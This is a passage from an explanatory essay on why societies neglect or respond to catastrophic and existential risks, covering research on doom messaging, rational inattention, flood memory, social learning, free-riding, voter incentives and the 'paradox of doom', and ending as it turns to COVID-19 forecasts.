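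Boeken and colleagues propose two other remedies. The decision-maker can reward forecasters mainly for good outcomes, with a small bonus for accuracy, or can estimate from repeated cases how much of the error was unavoidable. Their estimators require at least two observations of every action that anyone takes, which flood forecasts for hundreds of towns could provide but a single worldwide risk could not. Rewarding forecasters for outcomes also has a limit, since nobody would be left to pay or penalize them after extinction.

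### Do predictions of doom make people act?

Schubert suggested that an outright prediction of disaster might move people to act more than a warning would. This works in the gradual example only because, under the invented response function, people do more whenever the announced risk is higher. Experiments with frightening messages suggest that real people respond less reliably.

Gloomy messages seem best at getting people to do easy things. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and a "doom and gloom" message did the most to make people willing to share climate information on social media. Participants could also have trees planted by completing an effortful task. None of the interventions increased tree planting, and about half reduced it. In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*,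 people who read gloomy arguments were no more likely to take part in a real-effort task than people who read neutral information. When the researchers pooled all their studies, the gloomy text slightly reduced participation.

However, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports that a doom-and-gloom message may have made people more motivated to act against climate change, though two other interventions worked more consistently. Research cited in *Global heart warming* also finds that people who habitually worry about the climate do more to protect it, but this may be because people who already care about the problem both worry more and do more.

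Part of the inconsistency may come from whether people think acting would help. *Interindividual differences in environmentally relevant positive trait affect impacts sustainable behavior* notes that messages meant to frighten people about the climate made them more willing to act in some studies, had no effect in others, and in others weakened their belief that a response would work. The extended parallel process model, a psychological theory, predicts this. People who see a serious threat and think they can do something about it try to reduce the danger, while people who feel helpless try to reduce their fear, for example by becoming fatalistic. A South Korean survey about COVID-19, *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors*, gives the theory only faint support. Perceived severity and confidence in one's own ability to act were both associated with fatalism,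 but the full statistical model explained just 3% of the variation in fatalism.

An American experiment by Hayes and Clerk comes closest to Schubert's comparison. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* reports that participants became more fatalistic after reading that the pandemic was unstoppable and that fighting it might do more harm than good, while those who read that people's efforts to cope were effective became less fatalistic. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* reports that more fatalistic participants were also less inclined to support mitigation. But the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary prediction of disaster would discourage people, because "unstoppable" is much stronger than "likely, all things considered", and the first group also read criticism of the countermeasures.

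Schubert's suggestion therefore has little direct support, although these experiments do not refute it. Most of them varied how frightening or hopeless a message was, not whether it was conditional. They also tested members of the public, while the response to a large risk often depends on officials with budgets, who may react differently. If the theory about helplessness is right, a forecaster who leaves out "unless we act" gives listeners less reason to think their effort could matter.

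### When success looks like a false alarm

A flat prediction also puts the forecaster's reputation at risk. If people take a danger seriously and prevent most of the harm, those who see only how little harm occurred may decide that the danger was never serious. This is called the preparedness paradox, and Y2K is a familiar example. Countries also acted against acid rain and the ozone hole, but in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh cited the silence about them as a sign that neither had ever been worth worrying about. Similarly, years without a flood can persuade people to build houses on land that only a levee keeps dry.

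A forecaster could lose much of her credibility if people act on her warnings and no disaster follows. Suppose listeners think she is equally likely to be sound or to be an alarmist who warns of dangers that do not exist. She announces a 40% risk of disaster, people act, and nothing happens. A listener who takes 40% to be the risk whether or not people act expects this outcome 60% of the time if she is sound and every time if she is an alarmist, so the probability that she is sound falls from 50% to 38%. After three such episodes, it is 18%. If she had instead announced a 40% risk without action and a 5% risk with it, the same three episodes would have lowered the probability only to 46%.

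She would then have less influence when she needed it. If people responded half as strongly as they do in the gradual example, her next announcement of 0.40 would reduce the risk to 0.34 instead of 0.28. She could announce a higher number to compensate, but she would lose still more credibility if people again averted the disaster.

A conditional forecast protects the forecaster only if she publishes it beforehand. An alarmist could also claim afterwards that people had prevented the disaster, and the absence of a disaster is consistent with both successful prevention and a false alarm. Measurements of the danger itself can sometimes show which it was. If a town builds a wall after a flood warning and the river later rises two metres up it, the residents can see that the warning was sound, even though their houses are dry.

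## How attention to a risk rises and fades

People who have just seen a river rise dangerously high will probably take the next flood warning seriously, but their grandchildren may not. Economists and other social scientists have at least three ways of modelling how attention to a danger rises and fades. They treat attention as a scarce resource that people ration, as a product of recent experience, or as something people pick up from one another. These models are about inattention, so they leave out people who see a danger clearly but do nothing because they free-ride on others' efforts or discount the future.

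### Rationing attention

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018), in *Lack of preparation for rare events*, argue that people can be badly prepared for a crisis without being foolish. Thinking takes effort, so people think most about the situations they are most likely to face. Economists call this rational inattention.

A December 2014 draft of the paper, *Inattention to Rare Events*, gives the details. Tomorrow will bring either normal times or a rare event. Today, each person plans what to do in each case, and tomorrow has to follow the plan. Nobody knows the best action in either case, but people can get closer to it by thinking, and each person has only K units of thought to spend. A unit spent on one case halves the typical error in that plan. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the unit cuts the expected loss to a quarter. Someone who spends k units on the rare event and the rest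 on normal times therefore chooses k to minimise

p_r × L_r × 4^(−k) + p_n × L_n × 4^(−(K − k)),

where p_r and p_n are the probabilities of the rare event and of normal times, and L_r and L_n are the losses to expect from acting without any thought. The best choice is

k = K/2 + ¼ log₂(p_r L_r / p_n L_n),

or zero if this comes out negative, or K if it comes out above K.

Suppose a person has six units, the rare event is 256 times less likely than normal times, and L is 1 in both cases. The formula gives k = 3 − 2 = 1, so one unit goes to the rare event and five go to normal times. The expected loss is 1/1,024 in normal times and 1/4 in the rare event, or 256 times as much. With four units or fewer, the person would not think about the rare event at all.

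People think more about a rare event when more is at stake. If L_r were 256 instead of 1, the person would divide the six units equally. But the expected loss would still be 256 times larger in the rare event (4 against 1/64), because the person stops shifting attention once the two probability-weighted losses are equal. An organisation that performs well every day may therefore be very badly prepared for an emergency, even one it takes seriously.

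Maćkowiak and Wiederholt give two reasons why people might think little about an unlikely existential catastrophe, despite the enormous losses it would cause. The first is limited liability, which caps what a person can lose. An official who handles a disaster badly may lose a job, but not the value of everything the disaster destroys. People are less prepared for rare events than for normal times, so they reach the cap more often in rare events, and the cap especially weakens their incentive to think about those events. The proof requires that the cap not be too low. The second reason is that people often do best by acting as others do. If nobody else has thought about an emergency, one person gains less by thinking about it, so people pay even less attention to it relative to normal times.

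The result also depends on how much everyday competence helps in an emergency. If the best actions in normal times and in the rare event have a correlation of 0.3, even perfect knowledge of what to do in normal times removes only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variance in what to do in the rare event. With a correlation of 0.9, it removes 81%. If people can think more after the event begins, their losses shrink, but in this model they still divide their advance preparation in the same way.

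Inattention of this kind isn't always a mistake. If there were no limited liability and people didn't influence one another, a planner who wanted everyone to do as well as possible would divide attention exactly as people already do. But when limited liability caps a decision-maker's losses, society bears the rest, so the planner would want people to think more about rare events. This applies especially to extinction, because no decision-maker's private loss comes close to the total.

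Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, workers checked the emergency manual for how to vent a reactor and found no instructions for doing so without electricity. Yet an earthquake in 869 had sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region, and a safety commission had discussed it in 2009 with officials of the plant's owner present. The paper's other cases are the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers and the Greek debt crisis. In the months before each, market prices had implied a default probability of about 3%.

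These cases fit the model but can't test it, because Maćkowiak and Wiederholt chose them as crises for which people were unprepared. A test would also need rare events for which people had prepared well, and would have to show that those events were more likely than the others, or more harmful to the people in charge. The model also assumes that somebody could work out the right action just by thinking. That was probably true of venting a reactor, but may not be true of a danger that nobody yet knows how to control.

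### Learning from experience and forgetting

The analysis so far assumes that people know the probability of the rare event. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also consider people who have to estimate it from experience. In their example, people start with an estimate of 0.01 for each period and update it by Bayes' rule, so that after t periods with S events the estimate is (S + 1)/(t + 100). A hundred periods without an event lower the estimate to 0.005, and an event in the next period raises it back to about 0.01. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt expect the event to cause a large shift of attention. But in the basic formula above, doubling the probability adds only a quarter of a unit of thought, which cuts the expected loss in the rare event by 29%. The shift would be larger if people also responded to what others were doing.

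People buy more flood insurance after a flood, but the increase fades. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tracked how many Americans bought it before and after large regional floods. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for places that have just flooded, so changes in sales mostly reflect changes in demand. In the year of a flood, the number of policies per person in flooded communities rose by 8%. It peaked a year later at 9% above the pre-flood level (109 policies for every 100 before the flood), and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from that level.

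Insurance sales also rose by about 3% in unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, and the effect lasted five or six years. Local stations in markets with a flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Viewers did not seem to consider how relevant the news was to them. They bought as much insurance when the flood was far away as when it was close, and no more when the flooded county had a history like their own. In the flooded communities, less costly floods raised sales as much as costlier ones did.

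Someone with a perfect memory would react less to a new flood, and the reaction would fade more slowly. Suppose a homeowner estimates the yearly chance of a flood by dividing the number of floods on record by the number of years. After 50 years of records, a flood in year 51 adds 1/51, or 0.020, to the estimate. Nine years later it still adds 1/60, or 0.017. Now suppose the homeowner gives each year only 80% of the weight of the year after it. The weights then sum to about five, so a new flood adds 0.20 at first but only 0.027 nine years later. Gallagher found that models in which homeowners remember perfectly predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline, and that models in which they discount old floods fitted better.

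Insurance sales could have fallen without any homeowners forgetting the flood. Some of those who remembered it may have moved away, and newcomers may never have looked up the local history. When Gallagher assumed that residents knew only about floods since their arrival, many versions of his model fitted the data without any forgetting. Sales also fell faster in growing towns than in shrinking ones, as expected if newcomers were responsible, but counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly. If migration caused most of the decline, attention to a worldwide disaster should last longer than nine years, because newcomers to a town would have experienced the disaster elsewhere.

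In an article for the London School of Economics (2014), Gallagher contrasts the floods with a cluster of cancer cases. People seem to have updated their beliefs about the cancer risk much as a perfect-memory model predicts, but all the cases had occurred within three years. This suggests that people have more trouble using old information than rare information. Better records may not solve this, since American towns already display flood maps publicly and sellers of homes in the flood plain must give buyers the relevant documents.

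The 9% rise also started from a low level. According to *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk flood zones buy flood insurance, even though premiums cover only two-thirds of the homeowners' own expected costs.

Communities seem to remember floods for about a generation. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, examined 1,293 Czech settlements and seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the nearest river or stream than they had before it. In the next 25 years, they built about as low as before. Fanta and colleagues think the memory depended on living witnesses and that chronicles did little to change behaviour. The Czech University of Life Sciences Prague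 compares this with New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the governor of Louisiana vowed that nothing like it would happen there again, but Hurricane Katrina devastated the city 40 years later.

Builders may have returned to the water for reasons other than forgetting. They needed water every day, while a disastrous flood came once in several generations, so they may have remembered the danger and accepted it. Fanta and colleagues also think that a growing population ran short of safe land and had to build in flood zones. Their two measures of safety gave somewhat different results. New settlements stood higher after floods, but the share of them inside flood zones did not differ significantly before and after. The heights even rose more outside the Vltava river basin, the researchers' chosen flood area, than inside it, perhaps because many of the floods struck much of Central Europe.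 The study is therefore weaker evidence about memory than Gallagher's, though it covers a much longer period.

### Picking up concern from other people

Viewers who bought insurance after watching the news, without having been flooded themselves, had learned about the danger from others. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, model what happens when people learn about one problem mainly from others and about a competing problem mainly from their own experience. They start from American surveys between 2007 and 2024, in which about 60% of respondents said they worried about global warming. Only about 35% said it should be a top priority for the government, while about 75% said the economy should be.

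The model has two groups of equal size, such as supporters of two political parties. For each issue, concern in a group moves gradually towards a target:

target concern = (1 − s) × I + s × f(X).

I is the severity of the problem, which Yoon and Yang define as the share of people who would be concerned if everyone relied on their own experience. X is the share of concerned people that members of the group see around them, and s is the weight they give to other people. The function f exaggerates majorities, so f(X) is higher than X if most of the people around them are concerned and lower if few are. The parameter ρ determines how much each group learns from the other. At ρ = 0 people notice only their own group, and at ρ = 1 they give both groups equal weight.

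The population's concern about an issue, C, is the average of the two groups. If H is the issue that people learn about mostly from others, such as climate change, and L is the one they learn about mostly for themselves, such as the economy, then

priority of H = exp(C_H/σ) / [exp(C_H/σ) + exp(C_L/σ)].

The number σ determines how sharply priorities respond to differences in concern. If concern is 0.55 for H and 0.65 for L, and σ is 0.1, the priority of H is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. H then has a much lower priority than L, even though a majority is concerned about H. If σ were 0.25, the same levels of concern would give H a priority of 0.40.

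Yoon and Yang's main example shows how such a gap can arise. Both issues have a severity of 0.75, the groups ignore each other, and s is 0.9 for H but 0.4 for L. One group starts out slightly more concerned about H than the other, and conformity widens the difference. In that group almost everyone becomes concerned, so f(X) is about 1 and concern settles at 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9, or 0.975. In the other group almost nobody is concerned, f(X) is about 0, and concern settles at 0.075. Average concern about H is therefore 0.525, which is still a majority. Personal experience of L is strong enough to bring concern in both groups up to about 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4, or 0.85. With σ at 0.25, H ends up with a priority of about 0.21, although the two problems are equally severe.

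The bias reverses when both problems are mild. If severity is 0.25 instead of 0.75, the same arithmetic gives an average concern of 0.475 for H and 0.15 for L, so H gets a priority of about 0.79. Any severity below 0.5 can produce this reversal, because discussion within one group may lead its members to a worry that few of them would have reached alone. The model can therefore produce scares as well as neglect of problems that societies hear about second-hand.

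More contact between the groups reduces the bias, especially if it starts before they split. In Yoon and Yang's simulations, setting contact (ρ) at 0.2 from the start was enough to make H the higher priority. Raising ρ to 0.2 after the groups had already split changed very little, while raising it to 0.5 brought both groups to high concern. A small programme of dialogue between parties could therefore fail even if a larger one would work. Making the problem easier to experience directly, for instance with interactive climate simulators, would also help by lowering s.

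The survey figures support the model less than they seem to. The 60% includes people who worry only "a fair amount", so fewer people would call the problem a top priority even if nobody copied anyone else. Respondents could also choose several top priorities, and the figures for climate and the economy add up to 110%, whereas in the model the shares for the two issues must add up to 100%. Year-to-year changes in the two priorities did tend to go in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.77, but that is based on 17 pairs of years. Yoon and Yang chose the model's numbers to illustrate how it behaves, without calibrating them to data, and have not fitted it to any existential risk.

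### Unprecedented risks, slow risks and near misses

The models give different reasons to expect inattention, so they also disagree about which dangers people will neglect.

| Kind of risk | Rational inattention | Learning with forgetting | Social learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has never occurred | Little or no thought, unless the stakes are high for the people deciding | No surge of attention, but initial worry may persist | Neglect or alarm, depending on what others think |
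| It grows slowly | No thought until the risk passes a threshold, then a gradual rise | Attention follows recent events, with large swings | A long delay, possibly permanent |
| It produces visible near misses | More thought if the near misses raise the estimated probability | A quick rise that fades within years | Lasting concern if people experience the near misses for themselves |

A poor memory can be an advantage when a danger has never occurred. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 and updates it each year as in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's example. After 900 quiet years, they would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if they had a perfect memory. If they instead gave each year 80% of the weight of the next, their estimate would never fall below about 1 in 105, because older quiet years would count for less and less. For human extinction, the higher estimate might be more sensible,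 since survivors will always look back on a record without extinctions.

The social-learning model is less reassuring about unprecedented dangers. Nobody has personal experience of them, so s is presumably close to 1. If s is exactly 1, the severity of the problem drops out of the equation, and concern depends only on each group's initial level of concern. People can also listen to experts who have studied the danger, but Yoon and Yang leave that to future work. This is a serious omission for existential risks, because expert assessments may be the main source of information about them.

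Even a careful person can overlook a risk that grows slowly. In the rational-inattention formula, someone with three units of thought and equal stakes ignores a danger until it is 1/64 as likely as normal times. The risk could double four times, from 1/1,024, before the person gave it any thought. In Yoon and Yang's model, when social learning is strong (s = 0.9) and no one is concerned about a problem at first, concern stays near 0.1 even after the problem reaches maximum severity, because there is no concern for anyone to copy. With less social learning, priorities catch up after a delay.

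Forgetting, however, helps people keep up with a changing danger. If an accident happened once in 50 years and then once in the next 10, a person who counted every year equally would put the yearly risk at 2/60, or about 0.03. If the true rate had risen from 0.02 to 0.10, a person who discounted the past as above would put it at about 0.09 on average, much closer to the true rate. But this person would be alarmed after each accident and complacent a few years later.

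How people respond to a near miss depends largely on who experiences it. Gallagher's television viewers are probably the closest comparison, because they saw a disaster that could have struck them but did not. They reacted about a third as strongly as flooded communities, and for a shorter time. Most people would likewise hear about an escaped laboratory virus or a dangerous AI system only through the news. Yoon and Yang cite research in which party differences in concern were smaller among Americans who had suffered more directly from COVID-19. This suggests that personal harm can override group opinion, but a near miss that harms nobody may not have that effect.

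Gallagher's finding about less and more costly floods is also a reason not to assume that a more serious near miss will produce a proportionally larger reaction. But he measured what households bought, and a government can use a short period of attention to make commitments that outlast it. If a vaccine factory takes twelve years to plan and build but public interest lasts nine, the project may lose support before it is finished, unless legislators commit the money while the public is still interested.

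## Why people who see a risk may still not act

Legislators who remember the last pandemic clearly may still refuse to pay for a vaccine factory. They may hope another country will build one, or expect no thanks from voters. Yet they and their voters have an obvious motive to act, since nearly everybody would pay a good deal to stay alive.

### What survival is worth

The philosopher William MacAskill quantified this motive in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). He used the value of a statistical life, which American agencies estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

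Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 3.3 million lives among 330 million Americans. At $10 million per life, that is worth $33 trillion to the United States alone. MacAskill valued a cut of a tenth of a percentage point at over $1 trillion.

He does not expect anyone to spend such sums, but he thinks they reveal a latent desire for safety, which people will increasingly act on as evidence mounts that dangers such as engineered pathogens are real. He contrasts this with the view that the world will be almost totally blindsided, and adds that much depends on how soon and how gradually AI advances. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, expect people to act on at least part of this desire.

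Two participants in the discussion doubted that the official value of a life measures any such desire. Christopher Clay pointed out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Toby Tremlett, who organised the event, saw the figure as a way to choose between modest investments. He said a government would spend far more than $10 million per person to free a few hostages, and probably much less on some cheap ways of saving lives.

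This objection is strongest for large risks. The $33 trillion comes to $100,000 per American, more than the country's annual output per person. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use smaller numbers. They consider a ten-year American programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of nine billion, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department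 of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest number in this calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a vast set of worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and claim that the programme would avert a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they do not derive the figure from the effects of each measure. The programme would still break even if it cut the risk by only about 0.06 points. Their argument about pandemics relies less on guesswork. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, and the programme's pandemic measures would cost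 less than that.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones takes the development of AI as given and models a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety. Each dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the last, so the model accounts for the limit on what people can afford. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and money can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the ten years, even if people care nothing for future generations.

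Jones also shows when a sensible country would spend nothing. This happens when roughly

ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main case, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and even the first dollar spent would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations.

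A forecaster should not assume that people who spend nothing on reducing a risk have failed to see it. They may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that money would not reduce it much. Such people could change their minds abruptly if somebody found a measure that worked.

Both calculations concern how much spending is worthwhile, rather than how much governments will spend. They also give some reason to expect inaction. Shulman and Thornley believe that the United States is passing up a programme whose benefits, on more realistic assumptions, are more than twenty times its costs. If they are right, a large benefit has not been enough to produce action so far. MacAskill can reply that evidence of the danger is still weak and that spending will rise as the evidence gets stronger. But his argument doesn't establish how much spending will rise, which depends on who pays and who gets the credit.

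### Leaving it to others

When one country makes the world safer, it also protects countries that contributed nothing. Each country may therefore do too little, just as each of the ten boats sharing a fishery caught too much.

Shulman and Thornley's programme avoids this problem, if their numbers are right. Americans would gain $646 billion from it and pay $400 billion, so the United States would benefit even if no other country contributed. Free-riding matters more for expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and also cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would cost the United States more than it is worth to the country alone, but a coalition of countries could split the cost and all gain.

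A country may not pay for a measure that is worth more to it than it costs if another country might pay instead. Suppose that two countries each value a programme at $646 billion, that either could pay the whole $400 billion, and that they must decide at the same time without consulting each other. Each would rather the other paid. If both choose at random and each has a 38% chance of paying, neither can do better by changing its odds. The chance that neither pays is then 62% × 62%, or about 38%. With ten such countries, each is less likely to pay, and the chance that nobody does rises to 59%. Real governments can talk to one another, and one of them can step in late if there is enough time. This kind of inaction is therefore most likely when a danger moves fast and no country is the obvious one to deal with it.

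Whether people act also depends on the type of action. MacAskill and Trammell note that a single company, foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or fund AI safety research. A country that stockpiles masks keeps most of the benefit, so it has little reason to wait for others.

Restraint is hard because a country that gives up a dangerous technology gains little safety if its rivals carry on. Even if every country were willing to make sacrifices to survive, each might be unable to ensure its survival alone. Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and nations racing to build advanced AI may cut corners, and that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them released it.

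People may also hold back in company when they have nothing to gain from someone else's effort. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, model witnesses who are unsure whether a situation calls for help. A witness who steps in may feel proud, but will feel embarrassed if anyone disapproves. Let r be the chance that any one person disapproves, N the number of witnesses, and x the pain of embarrassment relative to the pleasure of pride. A witness steps in if

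(1 + x) × [1 − (1 − r)^N] < 1.

If embarrassment hurts twice as much as pride pleases and r is 0.12, a witness will act when there are three witnesses but not when there are four. An official who fears looking alarmist to colleagues may hesitate for the same reason. But Ng and Clifton limit their model to ambiguous situations without physical danger. They cite research in which the effect weakened or reversed when the danger was clear and the witnesses could help. Embarrassment is therefore a better explanation for silence about a speculative risk than for inaction after an obvious disaster.

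### Groups that must reach a target together

Experiments with real money let researchers separate free-riding from ignorance, because every player knows the rules. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues divided students into thirty groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common account. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability the researchers had announced at the start.

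| Chance of losing everything if the group failed | Groups that reached the target | Expected money per player if all gave half | Expected money per player if nobody gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The players responded to the size of the risk, and most of their failures to reach the target are easy to defend. When the risk was 10%, a group did better by ignoring the target, and at 50% it lost nothing on average by doing so. The failures at 90% are troubling because half of the groups missed the target even though reaching it would have left everyone much better off. Players in these groups understood the danger and could afford to prevent it, but they could not rely on one another to pay.

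People may also fail to cooperate when they don't know how much action is needed to prevent a loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with groups of ten players, each of whom would lose €15 if the group contributed too little. Players could propose a target and pledge contributions before they paid, but nobody could enforce a pledge. When players knew that the threshold for avoiding the loss was 150 contributions, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed.

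A simplified example shows why. Suppose each contribution costs €1. If everybody knows that the threshold is 150 and the group has made 149 contributions, whoever makes the last one pays €1 to save €15 of their own money. But if the threshold is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers, one more contribution reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the group but only €0.15 to the contributor, who will therefore keep the euro.

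In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could still cooperate if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Scientists could therefore make action more likely by locating the threshold more precisely, even if they didn't change how bad people thought crossing it would be. For many existential risks, nobody knows where the threshold lies, or whether there is one.

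These games probably exaggerate some difficulties and understate others. The players were strangers who could not punish anyone for failing to pay, whereas governments can write penalties into treaties, as they did to protect the ozone layer. But the players knew the rules and agreed about the danger, while governments may dispute both and must also answer to voters.

### What voters reward

Shulman and Thornley think a programme that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would be acceptable in a democracy, because about 80% of the years of American life it saved would belong to people already alive. They contrast it with a policy that put the existence of future generations above almost everything else, which could require higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care. Most citizens would reject that policy. But voters may tolerate a policy without rewarding it, and politicians have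 limited time and money for policies that win no votes.

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), in which Healy and Malhotra compared American presidential election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Preparation budgets were also much smaller than relief budgets, so some voters may not have noticed them.

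*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers an explanation for inaction that does not depend on voters being short-sighted. In its model, rational voters may distrust spending on prevention because they cannot tell whether it is needed or serves the politician's own interests. After a disaster, by contrast, everyone can see that people need help.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could discourage an honest politician. Suppose half of politicians are honest and spend on prevention only when a danger is real, which is 20% of the time. The other half always spend, because the contracts go to their friends. Voters who see the spending but cannot judge the danger will lower their estimate of the chance that the politician is honest from 50% to 17%. An honest politician who wants to be re-elected may therefore leave a real danger alone. If independent experts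 could convince voters that the danger was real, both types would spend, and the estimate would stay at 50%.

If voters are short-sighted, better evidence about a distant danger will do little to change politicians' behavior, but if voters are suspicious, credible evidence could change it quickly, as MacAskill expects.

Later research suggests that voters do not forget as fast as the first explanation implies. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) estimates that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote share in affected areas by about seven percentage points that year, and that about a quarter of the gain survived until the next election, in 2005. But these voters were grateful for relief, so the study doesn't show that they would have rewarded a government for preventing the flood damage.

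The difference between prevention and relief matters even more for extinction. A government that neglects flood defences can still win votes by helping the victims, and may neglect the defences for that reason. It could not win votes with relief after an extinction, but no voters would be left to punish it for failing to prevent one.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This reason for inaction would apply even without free-riders or elections.

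People who may die before next year have a reason to spend their money now. This reason weakens if they care about their descendants as much as themselves, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind. But extinction would kill the children too, so the risk of extinction is still a reason to spend now. In Growiec and Prettner's model, when each generation replaces itself, a family that values all its generations equally discounts the future only for the risk of extinction.

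Let M be the chance of extinction each year and u the value of each year that humanity survives. If both stay constant, the expected value of the future is

u + (1 − M)u + (1 − M)²u + … = u/M.

Let M be the chance that the world is destroyed in each period, and u the value of each period it exists. At M = 0.01, the future is worth 100u, and cutting M by 0.001 raises this to about 111u. At M = 0.10, the future is worth only 10u, and the same cut adds about 0.1u. The more dangerous world gains about a hundred times less from the same reduction in risk, because the remaining danger would probably destroy it soon anyway.

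This result depends on the assumptions that the danger lasts forever and that action removes a fixed amount of it. The table shows what happens without these assumptions. In the last two rows, the danger lasts ten years, and then the yearly risk falls to 0.001.

| Danger and action | Gain if M = 0.01 | Gain if M = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent danger, M cut by 0.001 | 11u | 0.1u |
| Permanent danger, M cut by a tenth | 11u | 1.1u |
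| Permanent danger, M cut to 0.001 | 900u | 990u |
| Ten-year danger, M cut by 0.001 | 9u | 4u |
| Ten-year danger, M cut by a tenth | 9u | 41u |

The paradox weakens if action removes a tenth of a permanent danger, and it reverses if action removes nearly all of it. It also reverses if the danger is temporary and action reduces it proportionally, because surviving the danger then leads to a safe and valuable future. Jones's model has both features. When he raises the initial risk from 0.5% to 1% and then to 2%, the best level of spending rises from 8.3% of GDP to 15.8% and then to 23.2%.

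Growiec and Prettner allow that, despite the paradox, people might still support a measure if they believed it would lower the risk of extinction. This exception covers most of the cases that matter, because nobody would fund a measure against extinction without that belief. Similarly, a patient with a deadly but curable illness has less reason to save for old age but more reason to pay for the cure.

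The argument works better for measures that are slow to take effect. If a research programme needs twenty years, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving to benefit from it when M is 0.01, but only a 12% chance when M is 0.10. People who expect disaster soon may sensibly abandon such research for something faster. A forecaster who saw only the research budget would then wrongly conclude that they had stopped acting on the risk.

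At the levels of risk that most forecasters discuss, the effect on patience would also be small. Even if all of Ord's one-in-six risk for this century were a risk of extinction, it would amount to about 0.2% a year. Growiec and Prettner report that models of whole economies typically use a discount rate of around 5% a year, and that experiments on individuals give an average of about 33%. Adding 0.2 percentage points to either rate would barely change what people were willing to invest. Growiec and Prettner offer no evidence that people who fear extinction more are less patient, so the paradox is a weak reason to predict inaction unless the danger is high, lasting and hard to reduce.

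## How COVID-19 tested expectations of inaction

Forecasters can give equally good reasons to expect that people will fight a deadly danger or do nothing about it. COVID-19 threatened nearly every country at once, though it was not an existential risk, and several people recorded early predictions of how governments and the public would respond.

Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (June 2020) compared some of these expectations with what had happened. Martin posted it on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. On 27 February, when forecasters on the website Metaculus gave the virus a 19% chance of spreading to billions of people, he had called the outbreak partly a test run for a real existential risk. By June he thought that he and many others had underestimated how strongly people would react.

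### Forecasts from early 2020

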